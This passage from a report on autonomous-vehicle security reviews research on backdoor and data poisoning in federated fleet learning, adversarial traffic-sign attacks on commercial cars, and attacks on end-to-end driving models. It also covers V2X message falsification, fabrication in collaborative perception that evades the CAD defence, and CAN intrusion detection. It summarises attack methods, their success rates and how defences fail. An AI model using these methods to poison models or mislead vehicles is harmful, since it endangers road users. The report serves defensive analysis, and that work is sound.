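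Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, make the strongest case against worrying about malicious members. They argue that researchers routinely assume attackers have impossible resources. Many attacks assume control of up to a quarter of the members. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control up to 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of members a realistic upper limit for an attacker who poisons the members' data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and rewrites the updates.

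Plain averaging held up fairly well when so few members were malicious. Data poisoning by 0.1% of members cut accuracy on small photographs from 86.6% to 85.1%. When 0.01% of members rewrote their updates, accuracy fell to 82.9% on the photographs and from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters, a substantial drop. With a robust aggregation rule, even 1% malicious members usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

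In a fleet of 1.28 million cars, the number of active Tesla FSD subscriptions, 0.1% is 1,280 cars and 0.01% is 128. Few attackers could buy that many. Someone might break into them remotely through a shared software flaw, but a person who controls the computers of 128 cars has quicker ways to cause harm than poisoning a model. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about phones, arguing that an attacker with that much access could steal passwords instead.

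But their experiments cover only attacks that lower general accuracy. Later work suggests that the standard rules handle backdoors badly. Dao and colleagues let an attacker control 10 of 100 members, and the server drew ten of the 100 at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify any picture with a small patch as a class the attacker had chosen. In one version, malicious members sent poisoned updates of ordinary size whenever the server drew them. In the other, they all took part in a single round and enlarged their updates, as in model replacement.

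| Rule | Success with ordinary-sized updates | Success with enlarged updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Trimmed mean made the patient attack more successful than no defence did, and Krum failed against the crude attack because the enlarged updates resembled each other. Neither defence is reliable when the type of attack isn't known in advance. Some attacks that also optimise the trigger got past nearly every defence, but part of their success had little to do with poisoning. One such trigger fooled the model in up to 60% of cases before any poisoning, so it was partly an evasion attack.

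Chen and colleagues agree that earlier tests exaggerated the danger. They calculate that if a federation has 100 members and draws ten per round, an attacker would need to control 71 members to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places. They repeated six backdoor attacks with random sampling, uneven data, unreliable connections and only 1% to 10% malicious members. Several attacks became weak or erratic, and one that worked on shopping records also ruined the model's normal accuracy. Several still worked well on photographs and text. The server used plain averaging, so these results apply to a system without a defence.

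Even 1% is ten times the upper limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, so the newer results don't refute theirs. The percentage also depends on the size of the federation. In a pilot project with 40 cars, one malicious car is 2.5%. If the members are companies instead of cars, one dishonest or hacked company may be a tenth of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues think contracts and professional maintenance make this unlikely, but they didn't test it.

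Fenaux and colleagues instead design for an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending his own. One such attacker among 20 members could defeat Krum or norm bounding and make the model misclassify pictures, with success rates above 90%. They broke seven defences in all, and the most resistant took four attackers. In their own defence, a detector first removes updates that are far from the rest, so the attacker has to stay close to the honest ones and can plant only a weak backdoor. The server then removes that backdoor by training the model briefly on a small clean dataset. The best versions of this combination withstood every attack in their tests. However, clean retraining barely weakened the lane-detection backdoor described earlier, and nobody has tried the combination on a driving model.

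In an experiment closer to driving, Mia and Amini trained a model to recognise traffic lights, with five malicious members out of 20. Nine of their 14 aggregation rules kept accuracy above 96% under all seven attacks, but most of the attacks seem to have been weak on this task, since plain averaging also stayed above 97% under six of them. The seventh attack planted a backdoor and enlarged the updates. Mia and Amini report the model's accuracy under that attack but not how often the backdoor worked.

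Sharing models can even protect vehicles from an attacker. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, simulated vehicles that learn to recognise malicious messages by exchanging models directly with their neighbours, without a server. When one vehicle learned alone, an attacker who poisoned about a tenth of its data made it accept more than 90% of the malicious messages that carried a trigger. When 94 vehicles shared their models, poisoning ten of them barely pushed the average above 20%, because the honest majority's models diluted the poisoned ones. The attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach 90%.

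In a large fleet, the dilution would be much stronger, but the attacker would rarely be absent. Suppose 1,000 cars in a million are malicious and the server draws 1,000 per round. The chance that at least one malicious car takes part is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each round would include, on average, one malicious update among 1,000. None of these experiments tests whether that is enough to plant a backdoor in a driving model.

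## Do attacks on perception that work in the laboratory work on real cars?

An evasion attacker doesn't need to access the training data or take part in federated learning. A printed pattern beside the road may be enough, if the camera picks it up and the car then does something wrong as a result. Researchers have argued since 2017 about how often both happen. A paper that year argued that makers of self-driving cars need not worry about such patterns, and within a year two others reported fooling object detectors with physical ones. Tests on cars sold to the public came later, and there are still few.

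### A pattern that survives the drive

An approaching car photographs a sign many times, from changing distances and angles. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 15 pixels wide at 50 metres and 75 pixels wide at 10 metres. Fine detail that fools the model up close disappears further away, and a cloud or a low sun changes the colours.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

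minimise (average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y*)) + λ‖δ‖

Here x is the picture of the sign, and t is a random transformation that tilts it, resizes it or changes its brightness. As in the backdoor formula, f is the model, L is the loss and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The last term keeps the change small. To hide a sign instead, the attacker uses a loss that is high when the model detects it.

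In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman used this method in one of the first tests on a production car. They drew a fresh batch of 32 random views at each of 3,000 optimisation steps, so a pattern had to work across 96,000 views. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey, so that an altered speed limit sign looked worn or sun-bleached.

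The engineers had no access to the car's model, so they optimised the signs against a model they had trained themselves. They then showed about 1,500 of these signs on a television screen, photographed them from different angles and distances, and tested the photographs on a second model. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of views. The engineers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

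About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those did so on almost every lap. This shows that an attack can transfer to a commercial product, but the printed signs had already passed two rounds of selection. Some signs unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, and the engineers counted that as a success too.

### Two gaps between a pattern and a crash

Shen and colleagues describe what can go wrong for the attacker, starting with the gap between the physical world and the model's input. Averaging over many views only partly closes this gap, and much of the general research on fooling models does not address it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 classic attack methods and marks only two as physical.

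The second gap is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. If the detector misses a sign in some frames, the vehicle may still behave correctly, because a tracker can make up for those frames.

The 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues is now mainly useful as history. It covers 53 papers that dealt with at least some of these difficulties, of which 48 presented new attacks and eight presented effective defences (three did both). More than 86% of the targets were in perception, and none were in prediction or planning. Only about a quarter of the evaluations measured what the whole vehicle did. For camera-based object detection, the most common target, only 7.4% did. Every attack paper in the drone security research that Shen and colleagues used for comparison had tested the complete system.

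Shen and colleagues built a platform called PASS and used it to test ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB, three published attacks that hide a stop sign from the detector. They ran a modular driving system in a simulator under 45 conditions, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. All three attacks looked highly effective when judged on the detector alone. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB each hid it for 50 consecutive frames.

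With RP2 and SIB, the car never ran the stop sign in any of the 45 conditions. With ShapeShifter, it did so only at 10 mph. The patterns worked best at close range, but by then the car had already detected the sign from further away and the tracker had stored it. A tracker deletes an object after it has been missing for a certain number of frames, and ShapeShifter hid the sign for long enough only at 10 mph.

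The reliability of this result depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving. Shen and colleagues compared detection results for the ShapeShifter attack in the simulator with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. That is strong, but the comparison covered only one attack and looked at detections, not braking.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) then tested these attacks on commercially sold cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but the four come from a published list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

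The researchers chose RP2, SIB and a newer attack called FTE, the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Because the models in the cars were unknown, the researchers optimised each attack against two public object detectors instead, YOLO v5, which is fast, and Faster R-CNN, which is slower but more accurate.

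Not every car could read every sign. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five functions to attack. Three attacks, two stand-in models and five functions give

3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations

The researchers put up each sign on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards it three times at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

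The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both stop and speed-limit signs. Two of the six set-ups tried against that function worked every time, but none of the six worked against the same car's speed-limit recognition. FTE, the attack with the best published record, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of the cars in this test.

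RP2 and SIB are also the two attacks that never made the simulated car run a stop sign. The results are not directly comparable, because the researchers rebuilt the attacks for each study and a symbol missing from the dashboard does not mean that a car would fail to stop. Still, a carmaker that relied on the simulator result might have wrongly concluded that its cars were safe from both attacks.

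With only three drives, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may involve attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues answer that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that changing signs by hand for 30 repeats would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts everything sold by the five brands, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

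### What a memory does to the odds

The researchers traced the low success rate to how the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A typical tracker drops a missing object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

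This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If the attacker can hide the sign with probability h at each chance, the car must miss it every time:

P(sign stays hidden) = hᵐ

If the attacker can fake a sign with probability a at each chance, the car needs to fall for it only once:

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

If a car checks for a sign ten times during an approach, each check is independent, and one detection is enough for the car to react, an attack that hides a real sign must work all ten times. A 90% success rate per image then gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% per approach. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once, so a 10% success rate per image gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% per approach, almost twice the hiding attack's rate, despite succeeding one-ninth as often on single images.

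The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the chances are independent. If glare spoils a pattern at one moment, it will probably spoil the pattern at the next moment too. In the extreme case, where all ten chances always turn out the same way, the car gains nothing from its memory, and the two attacks succeed in 90% and 10% of approaches. Real cars should fall between this extreme and full independence.

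Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of the formula to reassess the three hiding attacks. They measured how often each attack hid a printed stop sign at different distances, testing it against the detector it was designed for. They then estimated how well each attack would work against a car that remembers signs, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and different assumptions about how quickly the car stores a sign.

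| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated chance that it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE worked well close to the sign and far from it, but between 15 and 20 metres it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames. One such stretch is enough for the car to store the sign. Against detectors the attacks were not designed for, the estimated average was 12.6%, which is closer to the 6.67% on the roof than to the 51.6% in the original papers.

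But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car on which two of them worked did remember signs. The commercial models probably also differ from the public detectors in ways that make attacks transfer badly, but outsiders can't inspect them to check.

The slow speed on the roof matters too. The number of chances is roughly

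m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can read the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store a sign. With d at 30 metres and t at one second, a car has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 35 mph. If the attacker can hide the sign 90% of the time at each chance, the sign stays hidden in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. The roof tests may therefore have underestimated hiding attacks at ordinary road speeds. In the PASS simulator, speed had the opposite effect, since that tracker forgot a sign after enough missed frames and a slow approach supplied more of them. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of memory a car has can't tell whether a fast road or a slow one suits the attack better.

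### Signs that aren't there

If memory helps fake signs, attacks that create fake signs should work better on commercial cars than attacks that hide real ones, and the one recent test suggests they do. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or advertising to people but like traffic signs to a detector. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the generator's input until a detector reports the chosen sign. A second model checks that the picture still matches a description, such as a ghost painted on a board.

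The researchers drove two commercial cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. They moved each car away between drives so that it would not retain the previous sign. Someone in the back seat watched the displays, which showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the drives.

The DiffSign pictures did not fool most people. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so the posters are somewhat conspicuous, but that was about three times the share for older attacks made by changing individual pixels.

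Light affected how often the fake stop sign worked. In separate tests with a camera and a public detector, it worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The fake speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. By the formula above, even the night-time rate would almost certainly be enough to make a car that remembers signs store the fake stop sign.

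If a car only displays speed limits, the driver can see a misread sign and would presumably ignore a 5 km/h limit on a main road. The same error could cause sudden braking in a car that adjusts its speed to the signs. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether either car slowed down, but they did test the vehicle's response in simulation, using PASS. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten trials and never stopped for three older fakes, which worked only at short range and so left too little time to influence the car's decision.

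### Lasers, sound and radio interference

Some attacks leave the scene alone and interfere with the sensor. A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return:

distance = (speed of light × time) / 2

A lidar measures distance by timing reflections of its laser pulses, and a reflection that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 metres away. If an attacker's laser sends a pulse into the lidar at the right moment, the lidar records a point where there is nothing, and enough such points can look like a car. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds late puts the point 1.5 metres too far away.

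On a laboratory bench, the attacker can aim the laser once and leave it. A car at 60 km/h moves about 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so the attacker has to track a small, moving target while keeping the timing right. Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring the laser's capability on a bench and then simulating the attack in software. Shen and colleagues describe an influential lidar study that treated this capability as the number of points an attacker could inject, then added those points to lidar data in software. This is a sensible way to test a model on many scenes, but whether the success rate holds on the road depends on how well the bench measurement applies to traffic.

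Sound at the right frequency can disturb the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Electromagnetic interference can put coloured stripes across the image, and a bright light can create false spots or lens flare. Attackers can also send false signals to radar and satellite positioning receivers.

Shen and colleagues list only three papers that measured an attack's effect on the driving of a real vehicle, and none was about lidar. One altered the road surface to mislead lane detection in a system that controlled only the steering. The other two used phantom images on digital billboards and false radar signals, respectively, against systems that also controlled the throttle and brakes. By 2022, researchers had shown that some attacks could affect a moving vehicle, but most published success rates for sensor attacks came from sensors or models tested on their own.

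### End-to-end and vision-language models

The stop-sign attacks in PASS failed largely because of the tracker, which an end-to-end driving model may not have. Such a model may also be less sensitive to a single sign, because it responds to the whole scene. Three studies from 2026 test such models in closed loop, where each action of the car changes the next camera image.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two research models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. They edited the camera images to imitate blur caused by sound, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. All the other sensors worked normally. The simulator gives each drive a score:

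driving score = share of the route completed × penalties

Each collision or traffic violation multiplies the score by a penalty, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

The loss of 98% or more under constant blur is perhaps the least surprising result, since a human driver couldn't do much with a permanently blurred view either. The damage from occasional blur is more worrying. Blurring every 11th frame affects fewer than two frames per second, but it left Transfuser with a score of 36, which is what a completed route with two vehicle collisions would get (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).

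The other attacks gave erratic results. Under one level of electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 69.9 when every frame was distorted and 21.6 when only every 11th was. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in several interference runs but lower in the normal run, where it made so many cautious stops that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres, and each score appears to come from a single run. The experiment shows that faulty camera images can cause simulated crashes even when the other sensors work, but it can't establish how often.

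Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, aimed instead to make a car drive normally to the wrong place. In their scenario, the attacker drives ahead of the victim in a vehicle with a large screen on the back. The screen shows patterns that make the victim's model turn left, turn right or go straight. A rear-facing camera records how the victim responds, and if the victim isn't turning sharply enough, the software switches to a stronger pattern.

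The researchers prepared the patterns in advance for a particular map. Instead of averaging over views, they optimised each pattern against the worst background they could find:

minimise over δ (maximise over b of L(f(scene + b, with pattern δ), y*))

Here b stands for limited changes to the surroundings and to the navigation signals the model receives, and y* is the path the attacker wants. A pattern that works under the worst b within those limits should also work under milder ones.

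In CARLA, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, or 87%. The tests covered two driving agents, one of them a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images and language in a single network and produces a driving path. This system-level result is much stronger than a misread sign. The attack also avoids the problem of the weak stretch, because the attacker can see when a pattern fails and replace it.

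The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small robot car. This can show that a real camera picks up the patterns from a real screen, but it doesn't reproduce a full-size vehicle's speed, additional sensors or surrounding traffic. The main attack also assumes that the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one, and that the victim stays behind the attacker's vehicle for the whole trip. A robotaxi company that tracks its cars would presumably notice if one left its planned route, but perhaps only after it had gone some distance.

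Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, made nearly invisible changes to whole camera images. They report that these changes degraded the driving of both vision-language-action models and end-to-end models built from specialised modules, in recorded data and in CARLA. Many such models use the same type of network, the transformer, and the altered images often worked on models other than the one used to create them. This suggests that the industry's move to similar designs could make attacks easier to transfer. However, a poster cannot make a faint change to every pixel. The attacker would need access to the images after the camera has taken them, so the study leaves the first gap open.

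Models that understand language might also be attacked with plain words, such as a placard with a false instruction. Sign detectors seem to make little use of text. When Ma and colleagues left the word "STOP" out of their generated signs, people recognised only 19% of them as stop signs, but the detector still accepted 82%. A vision-language model may be able to read a placard and act on it. The three studies from 2026 don't settle whether it would, because their attacks rely on optimised patterns and image distortions, not readable sentences. A fair test would compare a false instruction with harmless text of the same size in the same place, to separate the effect of the words from that of an unusual object. Filtering out all roadside text would not solve the problem, because a car has to obey a handwritten "road closed" sign at an accident.

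### Overstated or under-tested?

The results look less contradictory when sorted by where the researchers obtained them and what they counted as success.

| Setting | Study | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Shen and colleagues | Two hiding attacks never worked, the third only at 10 mph | Car runs the stop sign |
| Simulator | Ma and colleagues | 10 of 10 trials | Car stops for a fake sign |
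| Simulator | Sahu and colleagues | Score fell from 100 to 0.13 at worst | Crashes, violations, unfinished route |
| Simulator | Sun and colleagues | 34 of 39 routes | Car reaches the attacker's destination |
| Small robot | Sun and colleagues | Hijacking reported | Robot leaves its route |
| Full-size car | Morgulis and colleagues | About 40% of preselected signs | Wrong reading or frozen system |
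| Full-size cars | Wang and colleagues | 2 of 30 combinations | Sign missing from the display |
| Full-size cars | Ma and colleagues | 97% of drives | Fake sign on the display |

All the driving results in this table come from simulators or small robots, and the results from full-size cars cover only what the sign reader reported. Nobody in these studies let a commercial car brake or steer in response to the attack. There are good safety reasons for this, but the second gap remains open for commercial cars, which matter most.

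Researchers may have overstated the danger. The original papers mostly measured success on single frames, ignored the car's memory and tested on public models. On commercial cars, hiding attacks failed in 84 of 90 drives, so it is wrong to claim that a few stickers can hide a stop sign from any car.

The other reading is that commercial cars have had too little testing for anyone to be reassured. The three studies on full-size cars covered at most seven models, in good weather or on closed ground, and the two recent ones don't say which results belong to which car. An average over several products also matters less to an attacker than to a researcher. Someone who wants to attack one popular model can rent it, try different patterns on an empty car park and use whichever works. If each new pattern had an independent 6.67% chance, 20 patterns would give

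1 − 0.9333²⁰ ≈ 75%

The real chance of success is probably lower for most cars, because when one pattern fails on a car, the others tend to fail too. Three of the four cars tested on the roof resisted every pattern. The chance is higher for the fourth car, because two of the six attacks tried on its stop-sign function worked reliably.

Both readings are partly right, and much of the disagreement comes from the difference between hiding a sign and faking one. Hiding a sign from an arbitrary commercial car seems difficult with the published methods. Faking one looks much easier, both in theory and in the DiffSign test, though a different team needs to repeat that test on more cars. For end-to-end models, the simulator results are serious enough to justify tests on full-size vehicles, but can't replace those tests.

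Robotaxis may differ from all of these cars because many use detailed maps, which could show a stop sign that the camera has missed. Wang and colleagues looked up 13 brands whose cars read signs. For 12 of them, including all those they tested, they found no evidence that the car checked its camera against a map or any other source. An attack that hides a sign from one of those cars might fail on a robotaxi, but a fake sign could still work if the robotaxi has to obey temporary signs that aren't on its map.

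## Can a vehicle tell when the messages it receives are false?

If the van on the far side of the SUV in Santa Monica had sent a warning about the child, the Waymo would have had to decide whether to rely on it. A digital signature proves that a sender with valid credentials sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the warning is true.

To sign a message, the sender's computer combines it with a secret key, and the receiver checks the result with a matching public key. A certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the public key belongs to enrolled equipment. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) describes the North American system, which gives each vehicle a set of short-lived certificates under pseudonyms so that outsiders can't easily track a driver. Someone without a certificate can't send messages that pass the check, and timestamps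 help receivers reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent. But, as with signed uploads in fleet learning, an attacker who controls an enrolled car can falsify the data before the car signs it. *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) noted that the usual authentication techniques can't distinguish a false value from a real one.

### Checking what a message claims

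Receivers therefore need misbehaviour detection, which means checking whether the contents of a message make sense. Cars send their regular broadcasts ten times a second, so a receiver can compare each claimed position and speed with earlier ones:

gap = |x₂ − x₁ − v × (t₂ − t₁)|

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions along the road that a car claims at times t₁ and t₂, and v is the speed it claims. Suppose the receiver tolerates a gap of 5 metres, to allow for acceleration and errors in satellite positioning. A car that claims to be moving at 20 m/s should be 20 metres further on after one second. If it reports the same position again, the gap is 20 metres and the message fails the check. But if it adds 50 metres to its true position in every message, the 50 metres cancels out when the receiver subtracts x₁ from x₂, and every message passes.

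Both kinds of false message appear in VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages that researchers use to compare detectors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) also uses the dataset's random positions, random speeds and deliberately delayed messages. A receiver needs other evidence to detect a constant offset, such as data from its own radar or a third car.

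Learned detectors combine many such clues. The one in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) is a small neural network. It takes up to 22 numbers per message, covering motion, timing and agreement with neighbouring vehicles, and classifies the message as honest or malicious. (As the title suggests, attackers can also poison the detector's own training.)

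A good score on the VeReMi dataset is weak evidence of safety, because the detector is tested on messages recorded in a simulation that has already ended. It might catch many false messages that no car would have acted on and miss one that causes a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a dataset that also records what the receiving vehicles decided and did.

### Sharing what the sensors detect

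In collaborative perception, vehicles share what their sensors pick up as well as short messages. They can share raw lidar points, features (the internal numbers a perception network computes from those points) or a list of detected objects. The receiver combines the shared data with its own to detect objects hidden from its sensors, but a malicious sender can add objects that don't exist.

The most detailed early study of this risk, *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024), tested whether one malicious car could add a false car to a victim's perception or remove a real one. It used 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected cars per scenario and the target less than 30 metres from the victim.

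If vehicles share raw lidar data, the attacker calculates where its lidar's beams would have hit an imaginary car and reports those points. To hide a real car, it covers the car with points from an odd shape that the detector doesn't recognise as a vehicle. If vehicles share features, the attacker uses its own copy of the perception model to work out which numbers to change. A lidar scan takes about 100 milliseconds, so the attacker uses the previous scan to prepare each change. If vehicles share a list of objects, the attacker only has to add an entry.

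| What the cars share | Adding a car | Removing a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

These success rates measure errors in perception, not crashes or braking. The test for adding a car was also lenient, since any overlap between a detected object and the intended spot counted as a success. Removing a car from a shared list almost never worked, because any honest car that saw the target still reported it. This is a security reason to share finished lists, although they contain less information than the other two.

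Zhang and colleagues also built a defence called CAD. Each car draws an overhead map of its surroundings, marks every area as free, occupied or unknown, and shares the map. CAD raises an alarm if the combined perception shows a car where a map from an honest car shows free road, or if it misses something solid that a map shows on the road. The attacker can also send a false map, so the receiver trusts its own map over those from other cars.

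According to the study's abstract, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation with a false positive rate of 3%. The detailed results show lower detection rates for the individual attacks, between 81% and 84%. The false positive rate rose to about 14% when the targets were pedestrians, whose small size makes a real conflict hard to distinguish from a slightly inaccurate map. CAD works only if at least one honest car sees the spot in question.

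For their road experiments, the researchers drove three connected Lincolns through eight scenarios at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. They recorded five seconds of each scenario, or 400 lidar frames in all, and applied the attacks to the recordings. The attacks succeeded in 79% to 95% of frames, depending on the method and the goal. In one scenario, the victim was turning right on green when the attacker added a false car about to cross its path, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to let it pass. In another, the attacker hid a car coming from behind while the victim pulled out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision. CAD detected 85.3% of the anomalies at a false positive rate of 2.6%, and its alarms came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or braking.

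The tests used real cars, roads and sensor data but emulated the consequences. Every scenario also included a third, honest car, which favours a defence that relies on another car's observations.

### Moving a car by half a metre

Two years later, some of the same researchers got past CAD with a much smaller falsification. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted a real car's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame. The victim's tracker registers the shifts as movement, and its prediction software extrapolates from this to a lane change that never happens.

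CAD ignores small conflicts because honest maps never match perfectly. Its threshold is about 2.7 square metres. A false car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide on an empty road creates a conflict of 9 square metres, well above the threshold. If the attacker shifts a real car of that size sideways by half a metre, the conflict is only

4.5 m × 0.5 m = 2.25 m²

In the driving scenarios, CAD caught between 5% and 13% of the attacks. LUCIA and MADE, two defences that compare the cars' features, caught between 4% and 9%. The researchers set every detector to a false positive rate of 5%, so random guessing would have caught 5% of the attacks.

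The effect on driving was less consistent. In simulated traffic, the attack made the victim predict in 19% to 50% of cases that the other car would come within 3 metres. On recordings from real vehicles, it did so in only 7% to 11%. The researchers also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with a victim that reacted to what it perceived. The victim braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average. When the attacker made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs. The attacker was the only other car sharing data in these runs, so no honest car could contradict it.

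The same paper proposes a defence, PoseGuard, which examines the features around the few objects that could affect the victim's path. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half of those on real recordings. However, it relies largely on the attacker amplifying some features to outweigh those from honest cars. In single-frame tests on simulated data, an attacker who didn't amplify them still moved the target in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of those attempts.

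Other recent attacks adapt to the defences. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, trained an attack to choose where, when and for how long to fake an object, using weaknesses that the defences reveal. They report that it reduced the defences' success rates by up to 62%. Attackers may not need a copy of the victim's model. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026), stealthy attacks transferred to different perception models without querying the victim's model.

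### Intruders on the car's own network

False messages can also come from inside the car. A message on the CAN carries an identifier and a few bytes of data, but nothing that proves which ECU sent it. An attacker who has taken over one ECU can therefore imitate another.

Learned intrusion detectors model the car's normal traffic and look for departures from it. The simplest clue is timing, because many ECUs send the same type of message at fixed intervals. If the usual interval is μ and it normally varies by σ, the detector can score each new interval Δt as

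z = |Δt − μ| / σ

Suppose a wheel-speed message arrives every 10 milliseconds, give or take 0.2. If an attacker's extra message arrives after 4 milliseconds, it is early by 30 times the usual variation, far outside the normal range. A detector can also check the contents of messages with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. It reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error raises an alarm. Medam describes a detector that combines an autoencoder with an ordinary neural network, and says it performs strongly on CAN traffic.

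Much of the evidence for such detectors comes from a few public datasets. One of them, SynCAN, is synthetic. The Car-Hacking dataset from Korea University contains traffic from a real car, into which researchers injected floods of messages, random messages, and false gear and engine-speed readings. ROAD, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adds masquerade attacks, in which false messages replace the real ones.

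A detector's high score on the first kind of attack may mean little, because extra messages disturb the timing and even the formula above would catch many of them. In a masquerade attack, the false messages arrive exactly when the real ones should. If the attacker also changes the reported speed gradually and keeps it within the usual range, each message looks normal on its own. The detector then has to identify a mismatch between the reported speed and the engine or brake data.

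Moving a detector to another car is just as difficult. Carmakers assign identifiers and encode data differently, so the same identifier may carry wheel speed in one model and door status in another. A detector trained on the first model could treat all of the second's normal traffic as an attack. A carmaker can retrain the detector on normal traffic from each model, but can't use the public attack recordings to measure how well the retrained detector works. Randomly splitting recordings into training and test sets also causes leakage, because messages from a single burst of injections can end up in both. A more convincing test would hold out whole drives, whole types of attack and, if the detector is meant to work on other cars, whole cars.

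### Why most alarms would be false

Rare attacks cause the same false-alarm problem here as for detectors of unfamiliar scenes. Suppose CAD works as well as its abstract says, and that one exchange of shared data in 10,000 is malicious. The chance that an alarm is real is then

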